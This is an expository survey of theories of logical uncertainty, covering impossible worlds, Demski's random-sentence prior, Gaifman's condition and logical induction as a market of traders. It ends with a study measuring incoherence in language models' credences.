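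A test then removes the worlds that Alice can see are impossible. An easy test might establish that 3 is prime but not whether 2^24,036,583 − 1 is. With more effort, she can apply a stricter test, which leaves fewer worlds. For example, if she has three numbers on her list and works out that one of them is prime, four of the eight worlds remain.

Another of their examples shows how someone could construct an impossible world without noticing. A rulebook permits female students to play sports and forbids female faculty to play. Someone who pictures the possible cases by applying each rule in turn will include a woman who is both a student and a faculty member, and who is therefore both permitted and not permitted to play.

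Both methods produce a manageable set of worlds, but neither uses the full range of assignments. In Alice's worlds, ordinary arithmetic is correct except for a few labels, and the rulebook's worlds contain errors only where two rules conflict. In practice, then, the choice of worlds again determines some of what the unrestricted view leaves to the weights.

### Worlds inferred from choices

In *Decision Theory without Logical Omniscience*, the economist Lipman (1999) offers a way to find out which worlds a person needs. He imagines offering someone a choice between $100 and the contents of a box. According to a rule on a blackboard, the box is empty if the 10,000th digit of the square root of 2 is a 1, and contains $200 otherwise. Suppose the digit is not a 1. Then the box contains $200 at every classical world where the rule holds, so the standard theory predicts that she will choose the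 box.

If she treats all ten digits as equally likely, she will value the box at 0.9 × $200 = $180 and still choose it over the $100. Someone who cares only about the expected amount will prefer the $100 if she gives more than half the weight to worlds where the box is empty. A more cautious person may prefer the $100 even if she gives those worlds much less weight. Either way, preferring the $100 shows that she considers an empty box possible.

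Lipman sees three problems with adding every impossible world at the start. First, in standard decision theory a person must rank every way of attaching prizes to worlds, and impossible worlds greatly increase the number of ways. It would be odd to model someone of limited ability by giving her more to compare. Second, some of these worlds look hard to justify, such as one where 200 times 1 is not 200. Third, the standard theory also relies on what she would prefer after learning that she is in any given set of worlds. Lipman asks whether anyone could have sensible preferences among three envelopes after learning that the first holds $10 more than the second, the second $10 more than the third, and the third $10 more than the first.

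Lipman therefore begins with ordinary worlds and with what a person would choose after receiving each consistent body of information. The rule on the blackboard is logically equivalent to the rule together with the statement that the box contains $200. If she takes the $100 after being told one and the box after being told the other, she hasn't recognised the equivalence. Lipman then adds a world where the rule holds but the box doesn't contain $200. He treats such worlds, like her credences, as part of a description of her preferences, and doesn't claim that she has them in mind.

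Lipman proves that a suitable set of worlds exists only if the agent's preferences meet certain conditions. One condition is that if she treats X as implying Y, and Y as implying Z, then she treats X as implying Z. She treats X as implying Y if she makes the same choices after learning both as she does after learning X alone. Lipman admits that this condition excludes an agent with a fixed amount of time to think, who may have time to infer Y from X, or Z from Y, but not Z from X.

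If every assignment of true and false counts as a world, weights on worlds can fit any credences a person has at a single moment, but they cannot fit every way she might respond to new information. Suppose that learning X would make her certain of Y, and that learning Y would make her certain of Z. Then she gives no weight to worlds where X is true and Y is false, or to worlds where Y is true and Z is false. Every world where X is true and Z is false is one of these, depending on whether Y is true there. So she gives no weight to those worlds either, and learning X would make her certain of Z. A person with limited time might instead become certain of Y on learning X without getting as far as Z.

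Lipman also excludes someone who can work out Y from X, and can work out Z from X, but cannot grasp both together. He further requires that, for any body of information, some ordinary world where it is true has positive weight, unless the information would leave the agent indifferent among all her options. Lipman notes that the representation would be almost trivial without this requirement, because all the weight could lie on impossible worlds.

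Lipman also shows that simple assumptions about a person's reasoning limit the worlds she needs. For the sentences p, "not p" and "p or not p", there are two ordinary worlds. In one, p and "p or not p" are true, and in the other, "not p" and "p or not p" are true. If she recognises every implication from one sentence to another, all the impossible worlds she needs can be built from these two. Keeping only the sentences true in both gives a world where only "p or not p" is true, and keeping every sentence true in either gives a world where all three are true. She never needs a world where p is true and "p or not p" is false. With this method, Lipman can identify which worlds fit a particular person, but not which ones a rational person ought to consider.

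### Learning and choosing with impossible worlds

*Impossible states at work* (Cozic 2005) works out how a person who gives weight to worlds that break the logical connectives could learn and make decisions. In one example, the person gives weight 1/8 to each of four classical worlds, which cover the combinations of sunny or not and windy or not. She gives the remaining 1/2 to a world where it is sunny but "it is sunny or windy" is false. Her credence is 3/4 that it is sunny, but only 3/8 that it is sunny or windy.

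If she learns that the first sentence implies the second, she removes the impossible world and doubles the other weights. Her credences become 1/2 in the first sentence and 3/4 in the second, which is consistent with the implication. Conditionalization determines her new credences, whereas I. J. Good's proposal only required her to restore coherence somehow.

The answer is strange, though, because a lesson about the word "or" has made her less confident of sunshine. In general, learning that A implies B removes only worlds where A is true, so it can never raise the credence in A. If the original credence in A is a and the removed worlds have total weight d, the new credence is (a − d)/(1 − d), which is lower than a whenever d is positive and a is less than 1. A defender can reply that much of her confidence in sunshine came from a world she now knows to be impossible. But the size of the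 drop depends on weights that her two original credences don't determine. If the worlds with sunshine but without "sunny or windy" had weighed 3/8 instead of 1/2, both credences would have moved to 3/5.

Cozic also shows that a modeller can restore the rules of logic one at a time. Suppose "or" obeys its truth table at every world, but "not" does not. With the weights in the table, the woman with credence 0.7 in A and 0.6 in "not A" must have credence 0.88 in "A or not A", because only the last row makes both parts false. Whenever "or" obeys its truth table at every world, the credence in "X or Y" cannot exceed the sum of the credences in X and Y.

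Cozic's example about decisions is someone who knows the formula for an insurance policy's payoff but cannot calculate it. Suppose she has $1,000 if nothing goes wrong and $400 after a disaster. A policy costs 17% of the amount insured and would add $450 to her wealth after a disaster. She cannot tell whether 17% of $450 is $76.50 or $765. If she insures, she will actually have $923.50 without a disaster and $850 with one. But she also considers an impossible world where the premium is $765, which leaves her with $235 if there is no disaster.

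Cozic applies the maximin rule, which recommends the option whose worst outcome is best. With correct arithmetic, the worst outcome is $850 with insurance and $400 without it, so the agent should insure. Adding the impossible world lowers the worst outcome with insurance to $235, so she declines it. This approach changes the worlds but keeps the usual decision rule. Cozic counts that as an advantage over the awareness approach, which is hard to combine with the usual rules in a way that affects choices.

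He acknowledges that impossible worlds are "frameworks, and not theories", since they make it possible to describe realistic states of mind without explaining which ones people have. His model also assumes that the person can apply the decision rule perfectly. She may get the premium wrong, but she always correctly identifies the option whose worst outcome is best.

### Whether a false digit of pi is worth a fortune

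One argument is meant to show that giving any weight to logical falsehoods leads to absurd bets. It relies on explosion, the principle of classical logic that a contradiction implies every sentence. The entry on *Logical Uncertainty* applies this principle to the googolth (10^100th) digit of pi.

Suppose a ticket pays $10 if that digit is odd and nothing if it is even. Someone with no idea what the digit is has credence 1/2 in odd and 1/2 in even, so she should value the ticket at $5. But one of the two possibilities is arithmetically false and contradicts the axioms, so together with them it implies everything, including that the ticket pays $1,000,000. Since she gives that possibility credence 1/2, the argument goes, the ticket must be worth at least $500,000 to her.

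Only worlds closed under logical consequence must make true everything implied by a false sentence that is true there, so it is a mistake to assume this of every world. An unrestricted world can make the wrong parity true without making "the ticket pays $1,000,000" true. If the digit is really even, she can give weight 1/2 to an ordinary world where it is even and the ticket pays nothing, and 1/2 to an impossible world where it is odd and the ticket pays $10, for an average payoff of $5.

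The argument would also prove too much, because the false parity equally implies that the ticket will cost its owner $1,000,000, which would be a reason to pay someone to take it away. At a world that contained every consequence of the contradiction, all these sentences would be true, and the ticket would have no definite payoff. Lipman therefore has to specify what each option yields at every impossible world he adds, rather than leave the amount to be deduced.

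The reply depends on the weights, because the unrestricted view allows a sensible price for the ticket but doesn't require one. Under that view, someone may give weight to a world where the digit is odd and the ticket pays $1,000,000. Each millionth of weight on such worlds adds about a dollar to the ticket's value, so she must give them less than about one part in 100 million to keep the value within a cent of $5.

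### Sets of worlds that no sentence describes

Elliott has a more technical objection. Standard probability theory assigns probabilities to sets of worlds. If one set has a probability, so must the set of all remaining worlds, and if two sets have probabilities, so must their overlap. With classical worlds, each of these sets corresponds to a sentence. The worlds where A is not true are exactly those where "not A" is true, and the worlds where A and B are both true are exactly those where "A and B" is true.

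When any assignment may count as a world, these connections fail. In the table for A and "not A", A is not true in the last two rows, which have a combined weight of 0.3. But "not A" is true in the first and third rows, so it has credence 0.6, and it is unclear what the 0.3 is a credence in. Adding a new sentence, "A is not true", to the language doesn't help, because worlds may assign either truth value to it, and some will make both it and A true.

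Elliott calls a set of worlds expressible if some sentence is true at exactly those worlds. For any two sentences, some unrestricted world makes both true, so the worlds outside an expressible set never form an expressible set. There are therefore at least as many inexpressible sets as expressible ones. In a language with only two sentences, there are four assignments, which form 16 sets, and only two of these are expressible. With three sentences, only three of 256 sets are expressible.

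If the sets that get numbers are meant to be what a person believes to some degree, then most of her beliefs are about things that no sentence can express. Elliott objects to a theory on which everyone has at least as many inexpressible thoughts as ordinary ones merely because of how the theorist chose the worlds, though he doesn't object to an occasional inexpressible thought.

The obvious remedy is to restrict the worlds until some sentence describes every set that needs a credence. Elliott argues that this brings back much of what impossible worlds were meant to avoid. He assumes only that any three mutually consistent sentences are all true at some world that doesn't also contain a blatant contradiction of them. It follows that the sentence describing the worlds where A is not true must be logically equivalent to "not A". The natural choice is "not A" itself. Choosing "not not not A"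 instead would give worlds where adding six "nots" to a sentence never changes its truth value, though adding two might, and nobody reasons like that. A similar argument applies to "and". The worlds then obey the truth tables for "not" and "and". Every other connective can be defined from these two, so every tautology has an equivalent written with only "not" and "and" that gets credence 1. "Or" and "if" may still violate their truth tables if the language treats them as separate symbols.

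### Replies to Elliott

A defender might accept that many beliefs are inexpressible. Philosophers have suggested that some truths about conscious experience cannot be put into words. Elliott answers that these sets of worlds have nothing to do with such cases. Suppose someone has some credence in the set of worlds where "roses are red" is not true. If that is not a credence that roses are not red, it is hard to see what she could be believing.

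The extra numbers could instead measure a different attitude. The 0.3 could measure how strongly the woman rejects A, while the 0.6 measures how strongly she accepts "not A". Elliott thinks this works for the worlds where a given sentence is not true, but not for the worlds where two sentences are both true. The worlds where A and "not A" are both true weigh 0.42. No sentence is true in exactly those worlds or in exactly the others, so 0.42 doesn't measure how strongly she accepts or rejects any sentence.

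The simplest reply is that credences belong only to sentences, as they do for Hacking, and that the weights are a device for calculating them. Elliott raises two difficulties. First, many theorems that derive numerical credences from a person's preferences, or from her judgements that one thing is more likely than another, depend on combining sets of worlds freely. Without these theorems, the numbers need a new justification. Second, if any credences in sentences are allowed, he sees no point in deriving them from weights, since it would be simpler to list them.

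But a list of the woman's credences would not determine her credence in "not A" after she learns A. Her credences of 0.7 in A and 0.6 in "not A" allow anything from 0.43 to 0.86, and the weights determine the exact value. Bets can also give the weights a meaning without any new sentences. Suppose a bookmaker offers her a $1 bet on "not A" and will refund her stake unless A is true. She should value the bet at 0.42/0.70, or $0.60. Her price for it and her credence in A together give the weight of the overlap, where both sentences are true. Bets with more conditions give the weights of overlaps among more sentences, and the remaining weights follow by addition and subtraction.

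That answers the objection that the numbers are meaningless, but it also shows that these weights would lead her to bet badly. She is willing to pay 60 cents for a ticket that cannot win, since at every classical world the bookmaker either refunds the bet or wins it. With weights of 0.01, 0.69, 0.29 and 0.01, she would pay less than 1.5 cents for it.

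## The view that beliefs need to obey logic only in the limit

Impossible worlds let a reasoner doubt theorems, but its logical competence then depends on how the worlds are weighted. Researchers in agent foundations, the mathematical study of idealised reasoners and decision-makers, instead keep coherence as a target that a reasoner would approach by thinking for ever. Its credences at any point along the way need not be a weighted average of any set of classical worlds. These researchers assess the whole sequence of credences, revised each day, and the program that produces it.

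One motive for this view comes from programs that act on what they can prove. *Math for AI safety* (2026) points out that such a program either proves a statement within its resource limits or doesn't, but a reasoner short of time needs something like a probability for statements it has not yet settled.

### Why no program can be coherent about arithmetic

No program can compute coherent credences that give the axioms of arithmetic credence 1. The axioms here include the laws for "every" and "some", so every theorem follows from them by modus ponens alone, and coherent credences must also give every theorem 1. Coherence also requires the credences in a sentence and its negation to add up to 1, so the program can't just output 1 for every sentence.

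Suppose a program could compute such credences to any accuracy. A second program could then go through the sentences of arithmetic one at a time, keeping either the sentence or its negation. Let K be the conjunction of everything kept so far, which has positive credence, and let S be the next sentence. Credence in K is the sum of the credences in "K and S" and "K and not S", so at least one of these is above zero. The second program computes both more and more accurately until it can tell that one is above zero, then keeps S or "not S" accordingly. The resulting list never contradicts itself or the axioms, because a contradiction would involve only finitely many of the kept sentences, and their conjunction would have credence 0.

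But no program can produce such a list. If one could, there would also be a program R that looks up the sentence "R outputs 0" in the list, then outputs 1 if the list contains the sentence and 0 if the list contains its negation. (A standard construction lets a program refer to its own code.) R's output can be proved in arithmetic by following the calculation through, so the list must be correct about it. This is a contradiction, because R is defined so that its output makes the list wrong.

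A program can compute coherent credences if they only have to respect the connectives. It can give every atom credence 1/2, independently of the others, and set the credence in any other sentence to the share of rows in its truth table where the sentence is true. This is slow for long sentences, but it always finishes. The obstacle to computing coherent credences appears only when the reasoner must also be certain of arithmetic.

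*Inductive Coherence* (Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2016) describes coherent credences as those a reasoner would have after proving everything provable, refuting everything refutable and settling on consistent credences for the rest. A program can't reach that state, but its credences can converge to it over time. Some obvious methods don't achieve this. *Logical Induction*, by Garrabrant and colleagues, mentions a program that gives each sentence credence 0 until it finds a proof, and 1 afterwards. In the limit, the program is certain of all theorems. But if arithmetic can neither prove nor refute a sentence, both the sentence and its negation keep credence 0 forever, so the limit is incoherent.

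### A theory built from random sentences

Demski, in *Logical Prior Probability* (2012), gave a method that does converge to coherence. It starts from an imaginary process that builds a theory by chance:

1. Draw a sentence at random from a simple grammar that makes short sentences more likely than long ones.
2. Discard the sentence if it contradicts those already kept. Otherwise keep it.
3. Repeat for ever.

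The credence in S is the probability that the process eventually keeps S. At every stage, at least one of S and "not S" is consistent with the sentences kept so far, and both keep turning up in the draws, so the process is certain to keep one of them eventually, and after that it can never keep the other. A theorem is consistent with every consistent set of sentences, so the process always keeps it eventually. Each run therefore builds a classical world that also obeys the laws for "every" and "some", and the credences are an average over these worlds. If the process starts with the axioms of arithmetic, everything provable from those axioms also gets credence 1.

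For example, suppose the grammar produces only A, B, "A and B" and the negations of these three, each with probability 1/6. If the first draw is "A and B", that sentence is true. If it is any of the three negations, "A and B" is false. If it is A or B, the next draw that determines whether "A and B" is true is equally likely to make it true or false. The credence in "A and B" is (1 + 1/2 + 1/2)/6 = 1/3. A similar calculation gives 9/16 for A and for B.

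No program can carry out step 2 exactly, because no algorithm can always tell whether a set of sentences is consistent. Demski's approximation estimates the credence in A over a series of rounds. In round t, the program draws sentences until it has either A or "not A". After each draw, it spends time t looking for a contradiction and withdraws the latest sentence if it finds one. The estimate is the share of rounds that ended with A. Any contradiction can be found in finite time, so undetected ones become rarer as t grows, and the estimate converges to the true value.

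In the early rounds, a sample may contain a contradiction that the search was too short to find. If the search could detect only a sentence alongside its own negation, the program would settle A, B and "A and B" independently, each with even odds, and half of the samples containing "A and B" would also contain "not A". Such a sample is a small impossible world. It resembles Hintikka's worlds, whose contradictions lie too deep for a given person to find. Here, though, depth is measured by search time instead of the nesting of quantifiers, which avoids Jago's complaint that nesting is a poor guide to how hard a theorem is.

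Demski suggests that these approximations behave sensibly when the proof of a sentence is too long to find in the available time. The program then treats the sentence like an unprovable one and assigns it credence according to how well it fits the evidence. Credence in a generalisation should therefore tend to rise as the program confirms its instances, though Demski adds that making this precise would take further assumptions about the approximation.

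### A prior that is coherent from the start

Under Demski's prior, credence in a generalisation does not approach 1 as the number of confirmed instances grows without limit. In *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic*, Hutter, Ng and colleagues (2012) want a prior under which it does, and they require the prior itself to be coherent. They adopt a condition due to Gaifman, which in arithmetic requires the credence in "every number is F" to equal the limit of the credences in "0 is F", "0 and 1 are F", "0, 1 and 2 are F" and so on.

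If a reasoner starts with credence above 0 in a generalisation, Gaifman's condition ensures that this credence approaches 1 as the reasoner confirms successive instances. After the first n instances, the reasoner's credence in the generalisation is its original credence in the generalisation divided by its original credence that all n instances are true. By Gaifman's condition, the denominator falls towards the numerator as n grows.

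To secure that starting point, Hutter and colleagues would like to give positive credence to every sentence that could be true. In full strength, this requirement conflicts with Gaifman's condition, as the sentence "no number encodes a proof of a contradiction from the axioms of arithmetic" shows. If arithmetic is consistent, every instance of this sentence is a theorem, so Gaifman's condition requires credence 1 in the sentence itself. But Gödel showed that the sentence cannot be proved from the axioms, so its negation is consistent with them and would also need positive credence. Hutter and colleagues therefore require positive credence only for sentences that hold in some world where, roughly, every object has a name. They prove that there are priors that meet both this weaker requirement and Gaifman's condition.

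Such a prior assigns probability 1 to too many sentences to be a model of limited reasoning. The axioms of arithmetic prove every true equation between particular numbers, so a prior that gives the axioms probability 1 gives these equations probability 1 too. Gaifman's condition then extends this to every true generalisation of them, and the same step applies to sentences with more quantifiers. If Goldbach's conjecture is true, the prior gives it probability 1 before any learning, whether or not a proof exists.

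No program can even converge to these credences. If one did, "the program's outputs for S converge to 1" would be a statement of arithmetic that holds exactly when S is true. Tarski proved that no formula of arithmetic defines arithmetical truth. Garrabrant and colleagues cite a stronger result by Will Sawin and Demski, which extends the problem to priors that are coherent only in a much weaker sense. A computable method can therefore have a coherent limit or satisfy Gaifman's condition, but not both.

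In *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026) look for the assumption responsible for the problem. Hilary Putnam had asked for a theory of inductive reasoning whose language could express scientific hypotheses and whose probabilities a learning machine could use. Gaifman and Marc Snir built a theory on a language containing arithmetic, but its probabilities cannot be defined in arithmetic because of Tarski's theorem. They therefore counted a prior as definable if a formula defines its values for simple empirical sentences. Mercier and colleagues object that those sentences contain no arithmetic beyond the names of numbers, so this definition gives up the rich language the theory was meant to have.

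They show that Gaifman's condition follows from the background assumption that every world contains the same named objects and nothing else. Once they drop this assumption and define probabilities in terms of what is provable, some priors do have fairly simple arithmetical definitions, though none of these priors is computable. Demski's prior, started from the axioms of arithmetic, is also definable in arithmetic but not computable, since a program can approach its values without ever computing them exactly.

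### Constraints that a limited reasoner can check

Christiano proposed requiring only as much consistency as a limited reasoner can check. His report *Non-Omniscience, Probabilistic Inference, and Metamathematics* (2014) suggests a tractable algorithm for assigning credences to sentences and updating them on observations. He describes the core difficulty as relaxing consistency without losing useful inferences or correct updating. He also treats mathematical theories as hidden structure behind physical observations, so an observation can count as evidence about an abstract mathematical fact.

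A technical note by Hahn, in *Scientific Induction in Probabilistic Mathematics*, describes work that Christiano and others did along these lines at a workshop in December 2013. A mathematician with finite memory has credences only in a finite stock of sentences, which contains the negation of each of its members. The credences must meet three conditions:

- A trivial truth has credence 1.
- Credence in X is the sum of the credences in "X and Y" and "X and not Y", whenever all three sentences are in the stock.
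- Two sentences have the same credence if logic proves them equivalent and every line of the proof is in the stock.

As in Gaifman's proposal for limited reasoners, the mathematician may be unsure of any theorem whose proofs all pass through sentences outside the stock.

Credences can meet these conditions without being an average of classical worlds. Suppose the stock contains A, B and C, their negations, and conjunctions of two of these at a time, but no conjunctions of three. Let A, B and C each have credence 1/2. For each pair, let the credence be 0 that both are true, 0 that neither is, and 1/2 for each of the other two combinations. These credences meet every condition, but they imply that A, B and C all have different truth values, which is impossible in a classical world because there are only two truth values.

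A bookmaker who notices this can win money. The mathematician pays a total of $1.50 for $1 bets on A, B and C, and gives away $1 bets on "A and B", "A and C" and "B and C", which have a fair price of zero. The mathematician's net payout from these bets is $1 if one or two of the sentences are true, and nothing if none or all three are true. The mathematician therefore loses at least $0.50 at every classical world, but discovering this takes a calculation about all three sentences together.

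Many sets of credences meet the conditions, and the workshop also discussed how to choose among them. Christiano proposed maximising a quantity like entropy, which measures how noncommittal the credences are. The participants also wanted credences to reflect statistical information. For example, if a reasoner learns that 90% of a long list of otherwise unrelated sentences are true, its credence in each one should be about 0.9.

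Christiano pointed out that Demski's prior fails this test. Suppose the reasoner learns that exactly 90% of a list of 10^100 sentences are true. Demski's process settles the sentences one by one, in effect by fair coin toss. After about 2 × 10^99 of them, it has assigned all the falsehoods the statistic allows, so it must make the rest true. Because it tends to draw short sentences first, the ones with short descriptions get a credence of about 0.5 even though 90% of the list is true. Hahn finds it strange to be so confident that short sentences are exceptions to the trend when nothing connects them to it. The note lists several possible remedies but presents none as a finished proposal.

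Garrabrant and colleagues' broader criticism of Christiano, which they also apply to Hacking, is that letting a reasoner ignore an implication until it finds a proof does not settle what credences it should have before then. That is the important period in practice, since people most need credences about calculations they can't carry out.

### Noticing patterns before the proofs arrive

Convergence to coherence doesn't fill this gap. A program could assign arbitrary credences to "the calculation outputs 0" until the calculation finishes, then switch to 1 or 0, and still be coherent in the limit. *Inductive Coherence* therefore also requires that if a fast method can generate sentences that always stand in some logical relation, the credences come to respect that relation, even if the proofs are too long to find in time.

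Suppose a program quickly writes down three sentences for each number n, and arithmetic proves that exactly one of the three is true. The sum of the credences on day n in the three sentences for n must approach 1 as n grows. The other conditions are that credence in a contradiction approaches 0, and that credences converge along any quickly generated sequence in which each sentence provably implies the next.

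The condition on triples also constrains credences in equivalent sentences and in theorems. Suppose arithmetic proves that X and Y are equivalent for each n. Then exactly one of X, "not X" and a contradiction is true, and the same holds for Y, "not X" and a contradiction. The credences in each triple have a sum that approaches 1, so the difference between the credences in X and Y approaches 0. If every X is a theorem, X and two contradictions also form such a triple, so credence in X approaches 1.

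To meet these conditions, the paper modifies Demski's process to draw random programs instead of random sentences. Each program prints a series of sentences, and the process keeps them if they are consistent with those it already has. A short program can print infinitely many sentences that fit a pattern, so a whole pattern can enter the theory in one draw.

This method handles logical relations but not frequencies, such as the fact that about one digit of pi in ten is a 7. A separate paper dealt with frequencies. MIRI's *New papers dividing logical uncertainty into two subproblems* summarizes the year's work by saying that the researchers had found out how to get each property individually, but that getting both at once was difficult.

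### Credences as market prices

Logical induction achieves both. It treats the credence in a sentence as the price of a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true. The construction has these parts:

- The market is a program that sets a price for every sentence each day.
- The deductive process is a program that publishes a growing list of proved sentences. On day n, for example, the list could contain every theorem of arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters.
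- A trader is a program that responds to the prices each day by buying or selling shares. It is efficient if the time it needs on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

A trader's possible net worths on day n are the values of its cash and shares in each classical world where every sentence published by then is true. A trader exploits the market if these values, taken over all days, are bounded below but not above. A market satisfies the logical induction criterion if no efficient trader exploits it.

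Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof appears on day t, the trader has risked about t/2 dollars. From that day on, every share is worth $1 in all the remaining worlds, so each new purchase gains 50 cents. The trader exploits the market because its possible losses are bounded while its gains grow without limit.

In de Finetti's argument, beliefs fail if a bookmaker has even one set of bets with a sure profit. Here the market fails only if an efficient program can find a way to make unlimited profit. The market can therefore make mistakes on any given day and still meet the criterion, but it can't keep making the same kind of mistake if an efficient program can recognise it.

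### Where the connectives enter

The logical connectives constrain the worlds used to value the traders' shares. In an example from Garrabrant and colleagues, arithmetic proves "X or Y" but proves neither X nor Y. A trader buys ten shares of X at 20 cents each and ten shares of Y at 30 cents each, spending $5.

| X | Y | Value of the shares | Net worth | Open after the proof of "X or Y"? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
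| true | true | $20 | +$15 | yes |
| true | false | $10 | +$5 | yes |
| false | true | $10 | +$5 | yes |
| false | false | $0 | −$5 | no |

Once the proof appears, the trader is at least $5 ahead in every remaining world, although no proof will ever settle X or Y individually. If the prices stayed the same, the trader could exploit the market by repeating the purchase forever.

The argument depends on the truth table for "or". If any assignment could count as a world, some worlds would make "X or Y" true while X and Y were both false. Those worlds would remain possible even after "X or Y" was proved and published, so the trader could never be sure of a gain. A published theorem affects the prices of other sentences only because every world must obey the connectives.

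The worlds may break the laws for "every" and "some" until the deductive process publishes the relevant axioms. Tautologies don't need to be published, because they are true at every classical world. A trader who buys a tautology at 50 cents is immediately 50 cents better off at all the worlds, however hard the tautology is to recognise. So the reasoner is judged by a standard that presupposes truth-functional omniscience, which the reasoner itself lacks.

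Prices in logical induction may break the connectives. The woman with credence 0.7 in A and 0.6 in "not A" could set those prices on Monday and be sure to lose 30 cents to a trader. This violates the criterion only if such opportunities go on for ever. Logical induction doesn't derive her prices from weights on impossible worlds, so Soares and Fallenstein's question about which impossible possibilities to admit doesn't arise.

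### How a program can find the prices

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that for every deductive process, some program meets the criterion. Their idea is roughly that, for any one trader, the program can find prices at which that trader makes no trades. The program can also combine many traders into a "supertrader" by adding up their orders. Each day it adds more traders to the supertrader and sets prices that the supertrader can't exploit.

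One obstacle is that prices and trades depend on each other. For example, a sentence might be true exactly when its own price today is below 50 cents. Traders should then buy shares in it below 50 cents, since each share is worth $1, and sell at 50 cents or more, since each is worth nothing. If traders could switch abruptly from buying to selling, no price would balance the market.

To avoid this, the definition of a trader requires the size of every order to vary continuously with the prices. A trader who buys when the price is low and sells when it is high must therefore trade nothing at some price in between. This limits the traders only slightly, since it amounts to letting them see prices with finite precision.

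### What the criterion guarantees

The main theorems share a method of proof. If the prices lacked some desirable property, an efficient trader could exploit the market, so any market that meets the criterion must have that property.

- **Convergence.** The price of each sentence approaches a limit. If a price kept moving between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could buy low and sell high without end. So the credences can't swing for ever as proofs arrive.
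- **Coherence in the limit.** The limiting prices are a weighted average of classical worlds at which every theorem is true. A theorem whose price stayed below $1 would be a bargain every day after its proof appeared.
- **Provability induction.** If an efficient program writes down a sequence of theorems, the price of the nth theorem on day n approaches $1. The proofs may take far longer than n days to appear.
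- **Frequencies.** If no efficient method predicts the digits of pi, the price on day n of "the nth digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents.
- **Open questions.** If the axioms neither prove nor refute a sentence, its limiting price is strictly between 0 and $1.

Provability induction is the clearest advance on Demski's method. Suppose a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but no general proof of this exists. Each statement "on input n, the program outputs 0, 1 or 2" can still be proved by running the program on n. These statements are easy to write down, so the market's prices for them approach $1 long before anyone could finish the calculations.

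The proof uses a trader who buys one share whenever the price of the nth theorem on day n is below 95 cents, waits for the theorem to be proved, and then repeats. The trader gains at least 5 cents each time and never risks more than about $1. If the price were below 95 cents on infinitely many days, the gains would have no limit. Garrabrant and colleagues compare the market to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who could come to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved results after verifying enough of his others.

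The theorem about frequencies supports the ordinary price of about $1 for a ticket that pays $10 if a digit of pi too remote to calculate has a particular value. Once the deductive process settles that digit, the ticket's price can move to $0 or $10, while tickets on digits further out stay near $1.

Something like conditionalization also works here. The prices conditional on a new axiom still meet the criterion, relative to a deductive process that includes the axiom. The daily price changes follow no such simple rule. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) concedes in its account of related work that the updating mechanism is not very transparent and that a more principled explanation may exist.

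### What the criterion leaves out

All of these guarantees concern the long run. Garrabrant and colleagues say the bounds on how fast the prices improve are poor. They call a market that meets the criterion a logical inductor, and they show that changing a market's prices on finitely many days never affects whether it is one. A logical inductor could therefore price "A and B" at $1 and A at $0 for the first billion days.

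The criterion therefore doesn't determine whether a particular credence is reasonable today. Someone who had just worked through the truth table for Peirce's law and still gave the law credence 0.5 would violate Pettigrew's norm. Only an endless sequence of credences can violate the logical induction criterion, because any finite sequence, however foolish, can begin one that satisfies it. A defender can reply that the criterion assesses methods of reasoning, and that a method is more important than any single credence. But two methods can agree for a person's whole lifetime and differ only afterwards, and one may satisfy the criterion while the other violates it.

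Another problem is that the algorithm is slow. It has to run more and more traders and search for prices that account for all of them, so it needs far more computation than any single trader it protects against. A narrower class of traders, such as those whose running time grows no faster than the square of n, would allow faster algorithms but weaker guarantees. The algorithm also doesn't select which sentences to work on. Savage's bettor wants to know whether calculating this digit is worth the effort, and a program that refines its credences in all sentences doesn't let her direct that effort. Garrabrant and colleagues call the result "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

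Logical inductors also have the weakness with generalisations that Hutter and colleagues wanted to avoid. If a generalisation is true but the axioms can't prove it, its price stays below some fixed value less than $1, however many instances the deductive process confirms. No algorithm can avoid this, because Gaifman's condition conflicts with a computable route to coherence.

### Traders limited to a few sentences

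One response to the lack of finite-time guarantees is to limit the traders so that a computer can check every bet open to them. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) does this to measure incoherence in the credences of language models, programs that learn to predict text. The measure is the largest guaranteed profit per dollar staked. By a known theorem, this equals the smallest change that would make the credences coherent, where the size of a change is the most that any one credence moves. For the woman with 0.6 in A and 0.5 in "A or B", the profit per dollar and the smallest change are both 0.05.

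Dragonevskiy then ranks traders by how many logically related sentences they can combine in one bet. For any fixed limit, the number of steps needed to check that no trader can make a guaranteed profit grows only as a fixed power of the number of sentences. There is no known fast method for checking full coherence, just as there is none for recognising tautologies. The credences about A, B and C that satisfied Hahn's conditions show why the limit matters. A trader who can combine only the three sentences that a single rule connects, such as A, B and "A and B", can't make a guaranteed profit from these credences, whereas the bookmaker who won at least $0.50 had to combine six sentences.

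In tests on models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, credences were already close to coherent when the questions had the same format. But a trader could make a guaranteed profit of up to 15 cents per dollar by betting across different formats, or on a sentence and its negation. Training a model against such bets cut the profits from negation about a hundredfold, but half of the training runs ended in uninformative credences. For example, a model with credence 1/2 in every sentence and its negation gives a trader who bets on negations nothing to exploit.

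Adding a term that rewarded calibration, the match between credences and how often sentences are true, prevented the collapse. In logical induction, the deductive process prevents it by continually revealing which sentences are theorems, so that traders profit from any pattern in them that the prices miss. Traders who know only how sentences are related can force credences to agree with one another without adding information about which sentences are true. The largest models tested often combined near-zero incoherence with near-total confidence, which Dragonevskiy regards as partly a failure of calibration.

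## The view that ignorance of logic is not uncertainty over worlds

Logical induction does not derive credences from weights on worlds. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker kept worlds as the basis of belief, and in his view all worlds are possible ones, where every law of logic holds. He thought a person can seem ignorant of logic because she does not know what a sentence means or cannot use everything she knows at once.

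Stalnaker's reason comes from a theory of belief that Soysal describes in *A Metalinguistic and Computational Approach to the Problem of Mathematical Omniscience*. A person believes X if she is in a state that, in normal conditions, she would be in only if X were true, and if she tends to act in ways that would satisfy her desires if X and her other beliefs were true. If X implies Y, a state that occurs only when X is true also occurs only when Y is true, so on this theory whoever believes X believes Y. And since all logical truths are true at the same worlds, there is only one logical truth to believe, which "A or not A" and Peirce's law both express. Hacking could let a person accept one of these sentences and doubt the other because he attached credences to sentences, whereas Stalnaker attaches beliefs to ways the world could be.

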